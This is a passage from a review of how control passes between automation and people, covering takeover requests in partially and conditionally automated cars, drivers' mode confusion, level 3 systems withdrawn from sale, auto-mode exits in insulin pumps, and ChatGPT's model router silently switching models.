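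A more useful figure is the time by which most drivers have completed a step. *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, from the German insurers' accident research group UDV, describes a simulator experiment with 60 people aged 20 to 76. It uses the time by which 90 percent had looked back at the road, which means one driver in ten took longer. A longer warning can reduce the number of drivers who respond too late, but the car still needs a minimal risk manoeuvre for those who do.

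The length of the warning also depends on how far ahead the car can detect a problem. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in the ten seconds that UN rules generally give the driver. At Drive Pilot's limit of 40 mph, it travels 179 metres. A car can easily give ten seconds' notice of a motorway exit on its map, but it may detect a broken-down vehicle too late, as possibly happened in the Xiaomi crash. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles rather than new kinds of alarm.

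### How long the car stays unsteady

A takeover is usually defined as complete once the driver turns the wheel or brakes. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) measured what happened afterwards. It analysed 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway at about 70 mph. In one drive, the automation switched off after six minutes each time. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds or more. After each switch-off, the driver had to steer and control the speed for at least a minute before the automation came back on.

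For about 10 seconds, the drivers made few steering corrections and the car stayed close to its line. Then the corrections increased sharply and the car moved about more in its lane. Steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds, by which time a car at 70 mph would have travelled more than a kilometre. Researchers who measured only the first 10 seconds could have mistaken the lack of steering for good control.

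The 40 seconds are how long steering took to stop changing. The study had no fully manual drive for comparison, so it doesn't establish whether steering had returned to normal by then. It also can't show how long drivers need to avoid a crash, because no sudden hazard appeared during these minutes. Still, a driver who has just taken over may be poorly prepared for a second problem half a minute later. Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Transitioning to manual driving requires additional time after automation deactivation*.

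Merat and colleagues found that drivers paid steadier attention to the road when the automation switched off on a fixed schedule. They attribute this to predictability, which fits the half-second advantage for anticipated requests in the meta-analysis. But in the other drive, the automation was designed to return control to people who had been looking away, so some of the difference may come from distraction rather than surprise.

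Lack of practice could make the unsteady period longer. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes a 1958 experiment in which people learned to keep a model aircraft pointing straight ahead. When they tried again one or two years later, they performed worse for about the first 15 minutes. A driver who mostly uses automation might face the same problem at every takeover, with only seconds to recover. Direct evidence that automation erodes skills is scarce, partly because proving it would require one group of people to give up automation for a long time.

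### When control keeps changing hands

Drivers respond faster with practice. The second takeover in an experiment was one second faster than the first. In the meta-analysis, 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, so many of the published averages include people who had just practised. A driver whose first request comes after three uneventful months could be considerably slower.

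Drivers who respond faster don't necessarily settle faster. Merat and colleagues saw the same 40-second pattern in later periods of manual driving. When such a period lasts one minute, the driver is steady for only the last 20 to 25 seconds before the automation returns. If the automation returned after 30 seconds and switched off again soon afterwards, the driver might never reach steady control.

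The theorems on dwell time can't give a safe minimum here, because nobody has equations that describe a driver. But they suggest that a dwell time chosen for the machine alone, such as the delivery robot's 12.45 seconds, may be too short when one of the controllers is a person.

The drivers also adapted to the switching rule. When looking away turned the automation off, about half of them learned by the third time to keep it on by facing the road. The researchers wanted this, though a driver can face the road while thinking about something else.

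Cancelling a takeover request raises a different problem, because drivers may have already started to respond. Suppose a car issues a request, then reclassifies the obstacle as a shadow two seconds later and cancels it. Some drivers will still be looking up, some will be reaching for the wheel, and a few will have braked and switched the automation off. For those few, the message "automated driving continues" would be false. It would be safer to keep the request active until the driver responds, and only then offer automated driving again. But this would interrupt drivers more often, which may teach them to ignore requests.

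A car that is unsure could instead ask the driver to watch the road while it keeps driving. If the problem disappears, the driver never has to take over. The disadvantage is that this adds a level 2 mode to a level 3 car, the combination that makes mode errors more likely. Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested this idea in *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation* with 32 drivers and a comparison group of 16. They also compared drivers who kept their hands on the wheel with drivers who only watched.

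### Requests that adapt to the driver

A fixed warning will be too short for some drivers and needlessly long for others. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict the driver's takeover time and add a buffer. For example, a car that predicts 3 seconds and adds 4 would issue its request 7 seconds ahead. If it detected a phone in the driver's hand, it might predict 4.3 seconds and issue the request 8.3 seconds ahead. This works only if the car has detected the need for a takeover by then, so the method suits planned exits better than sudden obstacles.

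It also requires a good prediction, and researchers have tried to base one on signals from the driver's body. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) measured heart rate, sweating and activity in the front of the brain in people who faced either a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle in a simulator. Meanwhile, they did nothing else, held a conversation or performed a memory task. The type of hazard affected their driving more than the task did, and pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than crashed vehicles. The body signals varied less consistently with the task.

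A car's view of the road might therefore be more useful than the driver's pulse for predicting how a takeover will go. But a moving pedestrian calls for a different manoeuvre from a stationary wreck, so part of the difference may reflect the manoeuvre required rather than the drivers' readiness. The tasks also left the drivers' hands free, and the meta-analysis suggests that a handheld device would have had a larger effect.

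In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) report two simulator studies, with 37 and 29 people. They compared takeover warnings of 4, 8 and 12 seconds, and icons on the windscreen with icons on a tablet beside the wheel. They suggest longer warnings and windscreen icons for non-hazardous events in complex surroundings, and shorter warnings and tablet icons for hazardous events in simple surroundings.

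The advice on hazards needs care because a shorter warning may get a quicker response, but Gold and colleagues found that drivers who respond quickly can respond poorly. Gomaa and colleagues timed a button press on the steering wheel, which measures readiness to take over more than the quality of the driving that follows. They compared fixed settings and derived their strategies from the results, so a system that changes its warnings during a drive would need its own test.

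Drivers who can't hear an alarm need another kind of request to take over. Chu, Lo and Huang (2026), in *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*, tested requests without sound on 40 people, half of whom wore earplugs under headphones that played white noise. Each person took over 18 times to avoid a construction zone. The request was an icon, a vibration in the seat or both. It gave a plain alert, pointed to the safer lane or showed where another car was approaching.

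People took over fastest when the request combined an icon with vibration. With this combination, a plain alert produced the quickest reactions but also the most abrupt manoeuvres, while information about an approaching car led to the gentlest. A plain alert may be best when a collision is imminent, and a more informative one when the driver has a few seconds to react.

Blocking participants' hearing had no significant overall effect. This is encouraging, but none of them reported hearing loss, and all were between 18 and 44. People who have been deaf for years may watch the road differently from students wearing earplugs, which could help or hinder them.

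### Trading control or sharing it

All of these experiments involve traded control, in which the driver and the car do the same task at different times, rather than shared control, in which they do it at the same time. De Winter and colleagues debate the two and concentrate on haptic shared control, in which the driver feels the car's guidance as a force on the steering wheel or pedals. If the car turns the wheel to the left with a torque of 2 newton metres and the driver turns it to the right with 3, the wheel moves right, and the driver can feel the car pushing the other way.

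The best argument for sharing control with the automation is that the driver never leaves the task. The aim is to keep the driver able to catch the automation's mistakes when it suddenly reaches its limits, rather than to improve steering. The driver's hands are already on the wheel, which removes one of the slowest steps of a takeover. A delay of a few seconds also matters less, because there is no moment when one party stops and the other has to start.

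The best argument for trading control rather than sharing it is that sharing benefits drivers little. De Winter and colleagues cite an earlier review that found only meagre improvements over manual driving. If a car can drive itself well on a quiet motorway, a driver who has to hold the wheel gets none of the free time that level 3 offers, and may still daydream. Trading can also work without a slow handover to a person. De Winter and colleagues count automatic emergency braking as traded control, because the car takes over when there is no time to get the driver's agreement.

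Shared control does not remove mode confusion either. A driver may not notice that the guiding force has stopped, or may fight it while it is active, as the pilots at Nagoya fought their autopilot. Shared control is meant to prevent such fights by having the driver and the car work towards the same goal, but the car can't always detect what the driver wants.

The debate ends in a compromise that favours trading control in simple surroundings and sharing it in moderately complex ones. This is plausible, because a driver has little to contribute on an empty motorway, while automation may misjudge things on busier roads. But few experiments have compared the two directly, so the compromise rests mostly on argument. It would also add another mode change, between trading and sharing, whenever a car moved from one kind of road to the other.

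### From the simulator to the road

Only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Zhang and colleagues found that more realistic simulators did not produce significantly different takeover times, but they grouped the real cars with simulators that move. The result is therefore weak evidence about takeover times on actual roads.

Simulator studies could underestimate or overestimate how well drivers take back control. Participants know they can't be hurt, so they may respond less urgently than they would on a motorway. But they are usually sober and awake, and because they have come to a laboratory to test an automated car, most expect something to happen within the hour.

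Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases that four vehicle manufacturers had reported, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. This does not prove that simulators exaggerate the delay, because the manufacturers' drivers were probably professionals who were watching an experimental car and had no other task to interrupt.

Real takeovers may also lack a clear starting point. In Wang and Zhou's data, many level 2 drivers acted before the automation disengaged, so timing from disengagement would give them negative takeover times. A level 3 takeover request provides a clearer starting point, but drivers may also act before it if they see the problem coming.

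Zhang and colleagues consider simulators more reliable for showing the direction of an effect than its size. An engineer can reasonably conclude from simulator studies that using a handheld phone makes drivers slower to take back control and that an alarm should not be purely visual. Choosing between a 7-second and a 10-second warning requires data from real roads, including data on drivers who responded late or not at all.

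## Surveys and observation of systems in daily use

People who use automation every day routinely experience takeover requests and automatic mode changes, which are rare in a simulator session. Researchers have studied everyday use by surveying owners, filming drivers and collecting data from cars. Car sales show whether people value the automation enough to pay for it, and insulin pumps offer a comparison outside driving.

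### What owners believe

In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, surveyed about 600 people who regularly used one of three level 2 systems, all of which require constant supervision. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of people with General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

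The institute suspects that design and marketing contributed to the differences. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, and its television advertisements showed drivers clapping along to a song. But most Super Cruise owners were over 50 and Autopilot owners tended to be younger, so the three groups might have answered differently even if they had all driven the same system. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) therefore warn that the findings may not apply to other owners.

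It is also unclear what people meant by "comfortable". Some may have believed that the car needed no supervision, while others may have known that it did and taken the risk. *Tesla to Germany* (Korosec, 2016) reports a very different figure that Tesla had published six years earlier, with 98% of its surveyed German customers understanding what Autopilot could and could not do. Tesla released it while German regulators were pressing the company to change the name "Autopilot", so it had an interest in a high figure. Both surveys could still be accurate, because an owner can understand a system's limits and ignore them.

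About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said that their system had at some point switched off and would not come back on. Both systems have a lockout that disables them after a driver ignores repeated warnings, but some of these users had confused the lockout with a temporary suspension. This mode confusion matters because Super Cruise can start steering again by itself after a suspension.

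A larger survey looked at this kind of mistake more closely. Between August 2023 and March 2024, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, questioned 1,260 owners of Tesla, General Motors, Ford and Nissan cars. They showed each owner a video of a driver steering gently from one side of the lane to the other, and asked how the owner's own system would respond. The correct answers differ by brand:

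| System | Lane centring while the driver steers | How lane centring comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | Stays on | It never left |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Stays on | It never left |
| General Motors Super Cruise | Stops | By itself, after the driver recentres the car and stops steering |
| Tesla Autopilot | Stops | The driver switches it on again |

Most owners of every brand thought their system stayed on when they steered. Only a small minority of Tesla owners knew that theirs switched off completely. A Tesla driver who moves over to give a lorry more room may therefore let go of the wheel afterwards, expecting the car to steer. Some designers defend switching off as a way to prevent mode confusion, because the driver and the car never steer together. The survey suggests this doesn't work if drivers don't know that steering switches the system off.

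Owners were also wrong about hands-free driving. Among Tesla owners, 45% thought their system allowed hands-free driving for 30 seconds or longer, as did 38% of Nissan owners, although both systems required hands on the wheel. But 59% of General Motors owners and 46% of Ford owners thought their systems were not meant for extended hands-free driving, although they were. The second mistake is much less dangerous because it makes drivers more careful than they need to be.

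The researchers' screening test probably hid some confusion. Before the survey, each person had to find the set speed, the car ahead and the state of the steering assistance on a picture of the instrument display. Half of the 2,982 people who got this far failed. The test was meant to exclude people who falsely claimed to own such a car, a real problem with paid online panels, but it also excluded any genuine owners who could not read their own display. Those owners are the most likely to be confused about the mode.

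Neither survey is recent, and newer ones cover other topics. JD Power (2026) questioned 2,898 US vehicle owners in April 2026 about their comfort with fully automated cars, but their answers give little evidence of whether they understand the partial automation they already have. Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey of transport specialists, who ranked misuse of driver assistance and distraction by in-car features above mechanical problems. They were giving an informed opinion rather than reporting on their own driving.

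### Mode confusion on film

Video sometimes records a driver's mistake as it happens, which a survey can't do. In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues analysed videos of 12 people who each drove a Tesla Model S for about 40 minutes on public roads in Warwickshire, England. They counted a mode confusion whenever a driver named the wrong mode aloud. This happened five times, to four of the drivers, and each time the driver thought Autopilot was on when it was off.

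One driver wanted to see whether Autopilot would leave the main road by itself, and held both hands just off the wheel, ready to take over. A slight touch on the wheel had already switched Autopilot off. When the car didn't turn, the driver took the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it", without realising that nobody had been steering. Another driver tried to switch Autopilot on, let go of the wheel and then saw on the display that it had not started. Drivers also misread the display.

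These mistakes closely match the survey's findings. The owners who thought lane centring stays on while they steer held the same false belief as the driver whose touch switched it off. The problem also occurs with software newer than the 2016-era version in the Warwickshire car. According to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, the American football coach Kyle Shanahan, who had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving for years, crashed in 2026 after wrongly assuming it was on and bending down to pick up a phone.

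Five confusions in eight hours is one every 96 minutes, but the rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower. The drivers were new to the car, and the original experiment required them to hand over and resume control at set points, which created extra opportunities for mistakes. But a safety driver sat beside them and prompted them when they missed a warning. The count also leaves out any driver who was confused and said nothing.

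Banks and colleagues report that drivers spent 21.75 minutes with their hands off the wheel, which is probably an underestimate. The car displayed a warning after 60 seconds without hands on the wheel and sounded a tone 15 seconds later. Drivers triggered 20 warnings and seven tones, and 20 × 60 plus 7 × 15 seconds is exactly 21.75 minutes, so the total seems to omit every hands-free period of less than a minute. Eleven of the 12 drivers triggered at least one warning.

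The researchers conclude that a person should either drive or have no part in driving, and that carmakers should skip the levels of automation in between. This is a lot to conclude from 12 drivers and no comparison group. The study better supports their narrower finding that alert people with a safety driver beside them can still be wrong about which mode the car is in.

Drivers sometimes know that the mode has changed but not why. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, an early version of Tesla's system for ordinary streets. Some said the system switched off at random, or switched off for inattention while they were watching the road. Like the accidental switch-offs in the Gothenburg study, such changes are unlikely to become predictable with practice.

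The drivers also switched the automation off themselves for reasons that had little to do with its limits: a passenger was uncomfortable, the car's hesitation might anger other drivers, or they enjoyed driving. The researchers found these drivers through online forums for Tesla owners, and 91% were men and 30% were engineers. If such enthusiasts can't explain why the automation switches off, typical owners probably do no better, though interviews of this kind can't show how often these unexplained switch-offs happen.

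### How often control changes

Measuring how often automation drops out requires both the number of events and the distance driven. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer recorded both in *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, lending Cadillacs with Super Cruise to 14 people in the Boston area for a month each. Over 5,514 miles with the system on, it disengaged itself 265 times, or about once every 21 miles. The number per driver ranged from zero to 52.

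At 60 mph, this is once every 21 minutes. The hands-off functions in AAA's 2025 test in Los Angeles switched off about once every 15 minutes, but in heavy traffic, so the two rates do not show whether newer systems are more or less stable. Both rates are far higher than most experiments would suggest drivers need to prepare for. A driver who uses Super Cruise for 30 miles on each of 250 working days would experience about 360 drop-outs a year at the Boston rate. This would provide plenty of practice at taking over, unlike level 3 driving, where a request might not come for months.

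In 89% of the 187 drop-outs that the researchers analysed in detail, the car stopped steering but kept controlling its speed. In the rest, it went straight to manual driving. The loss of steering alone is harder to feel because the car still keeps its distance from the traffic ahead.

Drivers looked at the road less just after a drop-out, when they had to start steering. In the five seconds before it, they spent 83% of the time looking at the road and 8% looking at the instrument panel or steering wheel. In the five seconds after it, these figures were 68% and 27%. Gershon and colleagues suggest that the drivers wanted to know which mode the car was in or why it had changed. Some may have been looking for the wheel, since they had been driving with their hands off it 78% of the time.

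Drivers with at least one hand on the wheel began steering after 1.8 seconds on average, and those with no hands on it took 2.4 seconds. Each of the 14 drivers had half an hour of instruction and an hour of training on the road, which is much more than a car dealer usually provides, so ordinary buyers might be slower.

People also take control when the car hasn't asked them to. American Press' *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (2021) describes research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which control passed between the driver and a hands-free system about ten times per drive. Most of these changes were not responses to danger. Gershon, who led the study, had expected people to switch the system on when they reached the highway and off when they left it. Designers who assume uninterrupted automation may therefore underestimate how many mode changes a driver must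 track.

Taking over from automation is harder than usual when the car is closing on the vehicle ahead. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 such takeovers and calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation disengaged than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

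The takeovers didn't necessarily cause the danger. A driver usually intervenes because the gap is already closing, and brakes take time to work. Researchers can't tell whether the driver made things better or worse without knowing what the automation would have done. But a safety assessment that ends when the automation disengages will often miss the most dangerous moment.

Larger studies have found behaviour that differs from what owners report. The IIHS respondents said they were more likely to eat or text when their system was on. NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (2018) covers 120 drivers and 216,585 miles, including 70,384 miles with both steering and speed assistance on. It found no relationship between using the automation and doing other tasks. The drivers may have behaved better because of the cameras, or because the cars of that period needed more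 attention from them. Safe-D's *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, based on 47 vehicles, found that people mostly used level 2 features on motorways, as the designers intended.

When a system drops out less often, drivers have fewer chances to be confused but also fewer reminders to pay attention. Cannon (2026) reports in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* that AMCI Testing, an independent company, drove 1,000 miles with the system and found its control of the car dramatically better. The testers warned that smooth driving led people to lower their guard and miss sudden errors.

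Carmakers could answer many of these questions from their own records, but they choose what to release. On its *Article 39* page, Tesla lists studies that support its requests for exemptions from driving-automation rules. One exemption would let the car start manoeuvres even when it detects that the driver is not paying attention. Tesla may well have good evidence, but it has a direct interest in the outcome, and outsiders need the underlying data to check that evidence.

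### What happens when drivers can steer too

The survey of 1,260 owners also suggests that the effort needed to restore automation affects whether drivers intervene. The researchers showed owners a video of their car, with its automation on, overtaking a pickup and trailer that had been weaving in and out of the next lane. Ford and Nissan owners, whose systems stay on while they steer, were 48% less likely than Tesla and General Motors owners to say they would keep both hands off the wheel.

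The absolute difference is smaller than this sounds. Only 9% of Tesla owners and 11% of General Motors owners said they would drive hands-free in that situation, compared with 7% of Ford owners and 3% of Nissan owners. When the road was clear, the groups did not differ significantly.

In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, offers the plausible explanation that drivers may steer less if steering always switches the system off, to avoid the trouble of switching it back on. Most of these owners did not consciously know how their system worked, so they would have to have picked this up as a habit. The survey recorded only what people said they would do, and people who like to steer may also choose different cars.

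### Level 3 cars on sale

BMW tested the market for cars with both partial and conditional automation, the combination that makes mode errors more likely in experiments. In *Road to autonomous driving*, BMW announced that it was the first carmaker to win approval for both in one vehicle. From 2024, a 7 Series in Germany could have these two systems:

| | Highway Assistant (level 2) | Personal Pilot L3 (level 3) |
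|---|---|---|
| Highest speed | 130 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Hands | May leave the wheel | May leave the wheel |
| Eyes | Must stay on the road | May look elsewhere |
| Taking over | At any time | Within a few seconds of a request |

These modes cannot be told apart by the position of the driver's hands. If a traffic jam clears and the driver changes from level 3 to level 2, the hands can stay where they are, but the driver has to put down any book and watch the road. The car drives itself in both modes, so its motion also gives little indication of the change.

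The level 2 system could also suggest a lane change, which the driver confirmed by looking in the door mirror. Drivers look in mirrors for other reasons, so one who did so while a suggestion was active could confirm the lane change without meaning to.

Both German manufacturers have since withdrawn their level 3 systems. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class in early 2026. A company spokesperson quoted by Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* said that the system offered customers little benefit and that a better one would follow in two or three years. US drivers had paid $2,500 a year for it, in addition to the price of the hardware. Mercedes had also ended its contract with the supplier of the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

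BMW then dropped Personal Pilot L3, which had been a €6,000 option, from the 7 Series facelift planned for April 2026. The company cited limited customer benefit and lack of demand, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* adds that the system needed expensive lidar and did not work at normal motorway speeds. BMW's level 2 replacement costs €1,450 in another model and works at up to 130 km/h. Its certification allows BMW to offer it in 60 countries.

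None of the companies' stated reasons concerns handovers. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) agrees that the price and narrow operating conditions kept the system a novelty, but adds that BMW had managed the handover problem without solving it.

The two explanations may partly overlap. People pay for level 3 because they want to read or work, and every handover interrupts them. First-time users of Drive Pilot in Germany got an average of only 3.2 minutes of automated driving at a time. A system that hands back control this often may be safe but still not worth €6,000. To find out whether handovers were also a safety problem, researchers would need the manufacturers' records of how often the cars asked drivers to take over and how many drivers responded late.

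The withdrawals are weak evidence about level 3 in general. Both systems were early, expensive and slow, and manufacturers elsewhere, including in China and the United States, face different roads, prices and competitors. Drivers who move to the level 2 replacements will have one fewer mode to track, but they will have to supervise the car all the time.

### Insulin pumps that leave automatic mode

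People with type 1 diabetes have used devices with a similar division of labour for about a decade. A hybrid closed-loop pump reads a glucose sensor under the skin and adjusts the insulin supply automatically. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* explains that it is "hybrid" because the wearer still has to program a dose at meals. The first on the market was Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which US regulators approved in 2016. Its algorithm uses conventional control engineering rather than AI.

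In Auto Mode, the 670G adjusted the background insulin supply every five minutes. In manual mode, the wearer managed the settings, as with an older pump. According to *Current Diabetes Technology*, to use Auto Mode the wearer had to prick a finger and enter a blood glucose reading every 12 hours, or 730 times a year, and again whenever the pump prompted for one. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* gives two to four finger pricks a day, or up to 1,460 a year.

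This rule made sense because the sensor can drift, and if it reads too high, the pump will give too much insulin. Leaving Auto Mode when the readings are doubtful is a forward switch that protects the wearer, and a finger prick provides independent evidence before the return switch. But the wearer has to do the work, possibly in the middle of the night.

The same pump could also stop insulin automatically up to 30 minutes before glucose was predicted to reach a preset low level, and restart it once glucose had recovered. This automatic restart addresses the danger of high blood sugar in the simulated pancreas described earlier. The pump could restart by itself because the sensor was still trustworthy, but it needed the wearer when the sensor was in doubt.

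Wearers benefited while Auto Mode was on. In the trial that led to the pump's approval, 94 adults and 30 adolescents used it for three months. According to *New closed-loop insulin systems*, adults' time in the target glucose range rose from 69% to 74%, and adolescents' from 60% to 67%. The trial had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention participants receive.

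Whether people keep using such a pump depends partly on how they start. *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system* describes children and adolescents who moved from injections to the 670G with planned training. Nobody dropped out in three months, and the median participant wore the sensor 92% of the time. This shows that young people can manage the workload with good support. But 21% of eligible candidates had declined to join the study, and three months is too short to tell whether participants would tire of the pump.

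Researchers can detect a gradual loss of interest only by measuring the same people repeatedly. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* (Vijayanand, Stevenson and colleagues, 2022) recorded 71 children's time in closed loop after four weeks, three months and six months. Clinic records have the further advantage of including families who did not volunteer for a trial.

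Medtronic's later 780G also gives correction doses automatically and lets the wearer adjust the glucose target. The FLAIR study compared it with the 670G in adolescents and young adults. The newer system kept their glucose in the target range for longer, with a similar amount of low blood sugar, and produced fewer alerts. Many alerts don't involve an exit from automatic mode, so fewer alerts don't necessarily mean fewer exits.

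The largest set of data on the 780G comes from its manufacturer, Medtronic. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* (Da Silva, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) analysed uploads from 4,120 users in nine countries, and most of the researchers worked for the company. Data on this scale can show how a pump performs outside a trial, but people who stop using the pump also stop uploading, so the average describes those who kept using it.

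Suppose 100 people start using a pump, 30 give up, and the other 70 spend 90% of their time in automatic mode. The uploads will show 90%, but the average for everyone who started is 63%. If only 10 of 100 people give up on a newer pump and the other 90 also spend 90% of their time in automatic mode, the uploads will again show 90%, although the average for everyone who started has risen to 81%. An improvement that mainly kept people from giving up would not show up in the company's figures.

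## Chat assistants and software agents that switch models or modes

A chat assistant can change controllers far more often than a car or an insulin pump, because the service can send each message to a different model. Software agents, which use a language model to operate tools such as file editors and databases, also change what they are allowed to do.

| What changes | Typical trigger | What the user can see |
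|---|---|---|
| A router picks a model for each request | Difficulty or topic of the message | Sometimes a model name or a longer wait, often only the answer |
| The service falls back to another model | A safeguard, usage limit or outage | A notice in some products, nothing in others |
| An agent goes from planning to acting | The user approves a plan or changes a setting | Usually a label and a list of the agent's actions |
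| A bot hands a customer to a person | The customer asks, or the bot can't help | Usually a message, a wait and a new name |

The handover from a bot to a person most resembles a takeover request in a car, except that an employee takes over instead of the user. The bot may stop answering before anyone has read the conversation, which leaves nobody in charge. The employee needs to know what the bot has already promised, and the customer needs to know when a person has started reading.

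### The first days of ChatGPT's router

OpenAI put a router at the centre of ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The name GPT-5 covered several models, including a fast main model, a slower "thinking" model and smaller versions of both. According to Fortune (2025), chief executive Sam Altman had presented the router as a way to spare users a confusing list of models.

GPT-5's router, which chooses the model that answers, broke on the first day. Altman wrote that it had been out of action for "a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", in a post reproduced on the programmer Willison's blog (2025). Altman promised to adjust how the router chooses a model and to show more clearly which model was answering. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports that these remarks were among Altman's replies to a wave of complaints.

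Pilots and drivers often discover a mode change from the vehicle's motion, and ChatGPT's users similarly had to judge the router by the answers they received. A poor answer is a much less clear sign than a car that fails to slow down, because it could come from the wrong model, from an occasional mistake by the right one, or from a badly worded question.

OpenAI soon added manual "Fast" and "Thinking" modes alongside "Auto". The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that users could also see which model had written an answer by hovering over the "Regenerate" button. They could do this only after the answer had arrived, and only those who looked for the information would find it. According to Raskin's account of modes, an indicator outside the user's attention does little to prevent errors.

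ChatGPT could switch models even when the user had chosen a mode by hand. After 3,000 messages a week in Thinking mode, it automatically moved the user to a smaller model, according to The Decoder. Some users suspected that OpenAI was using the router to send them to cheaper models to save money. Users who can't see why a model was selected can't test that suspicion.

### Rerouting sensitive conversations

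In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Later that month, subscribers noticed that ChatGPT was replacing the model they had selected. One, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, complained of "silent overrides". On OpenAI's forum, a user in the thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* reported that a question about politics in an imaginary company had triggered the switch.

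Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system switched models one message at a time and only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* points out that the model could therefore change during a conversation without the user noticing.

This was an indirect mode change, and an answer "when asked" helps only people who already suspect one. Each message is also routed separately, so if a user asks "Which model are you?" after a sensitive exchange, the question isn't sensitive and the default model may answer it, correctly naming itself. The user could then wrongly conclude that the default model also wrote the previous reply.

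OpenAI had a good reason to switch quickly, since a person in distress may need a more careful answer at once. The Simplex tests support putting any delay on the switch back. But Turley described nothing that would stop a conversation near the boundary from alternating between two models. Keeping the careful model for several more messages would make this less frequent but would prolong the effect of a false alarm like the one about the imaginary company.

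Announcing the switch also has a drawback, because a distressed person might read "we have moved you to another model" as a rebuke. A small, permanent model name beside each reply would identify the model without interrupting the conversation. The complaints show that some people noticed and resented the switch, but not how many conversations it affected or whether the replies were worse.

### What the products disclose

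OpenAI has since made automatic switching even less visible. In March 2026, it replaced the Auto option in the main menu with a choice of Instant, Thinking or Pro. Automatic switching became a setting under "Configure" and stayed on for anyone whose last chat had used Auto, according to the release note copied in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). A user who had forgotten that the setting was on could select Instant and still get answers from Thinking.

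OpenAI says on its help page for GPT-5.5, a model from later in 2026, that users who select Thinking always see a trace of the model's reasoning. When Instant passes a request to Thinking, the trace may not appear if the reasoning is brief. The trace is therefore a less reliable cue when the system makes the switch than when the user does.

Administrators can also change what a mode does. In company and university accounts, OpenAI lets them redirect Auto's reasoning requests to the smaller Thinking mini model. Someone who uses Auto at work and at home may then get different models for the same question under the same label.

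By October 2026, chats on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans used GPT-6 Sol, and those on the Free and Go plans used GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Users could choose a reasoning level from Instant to Extra High. The Pro level above these used a different model, GPT-6 Astra, which lacked the interactive displays available at the other levels. A setting that appears to control only reasoning effort therefore also changes the mode at its highest level. In the Codex desktop app for programming, by contrast, OpenAI kept the user's manually selected model when it introduced new ones.

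According to Google's documentation in late 2025, its programming tool Gemini CLI asked users by default before switching from a model that had failed or run out of quota. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a similar tool, described an automatic switch from the larger Opus model to Sonnet for some subscribers after they reached a usage threshold. Both products have changed quickly, so they may now behave differently. Asking first makes the switch hard to miss, but it also stops a long task until somebody responds.

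Some theoretical work on routing avoids this problem by assuming that users know the routing policy. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) analyzes a provider that tries one of two models and may pass a failed task to the other. The user observes this policy before deciding whether to give up. A model's net value to the user on each attempt is *Vp* − *t*, where *V* is the value of success, *p* its probability and *t* the burden of trying. If success is worth 10, a small model with *p* = 0.5 and *t* = 1 has a net value of 4, and a large one with *p* = 0.8 and *t* = 5 has a net value of 3. Users who can't observe the policy don't know which of these values applies.

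### What the next model inherits

A model that takes over mid-conversation has to continue from text that another model wrote. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by having one model write the early turns and another write only the last. They tested every ordered pair of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks, and compared the results with those of the second model when it wrote every turn.

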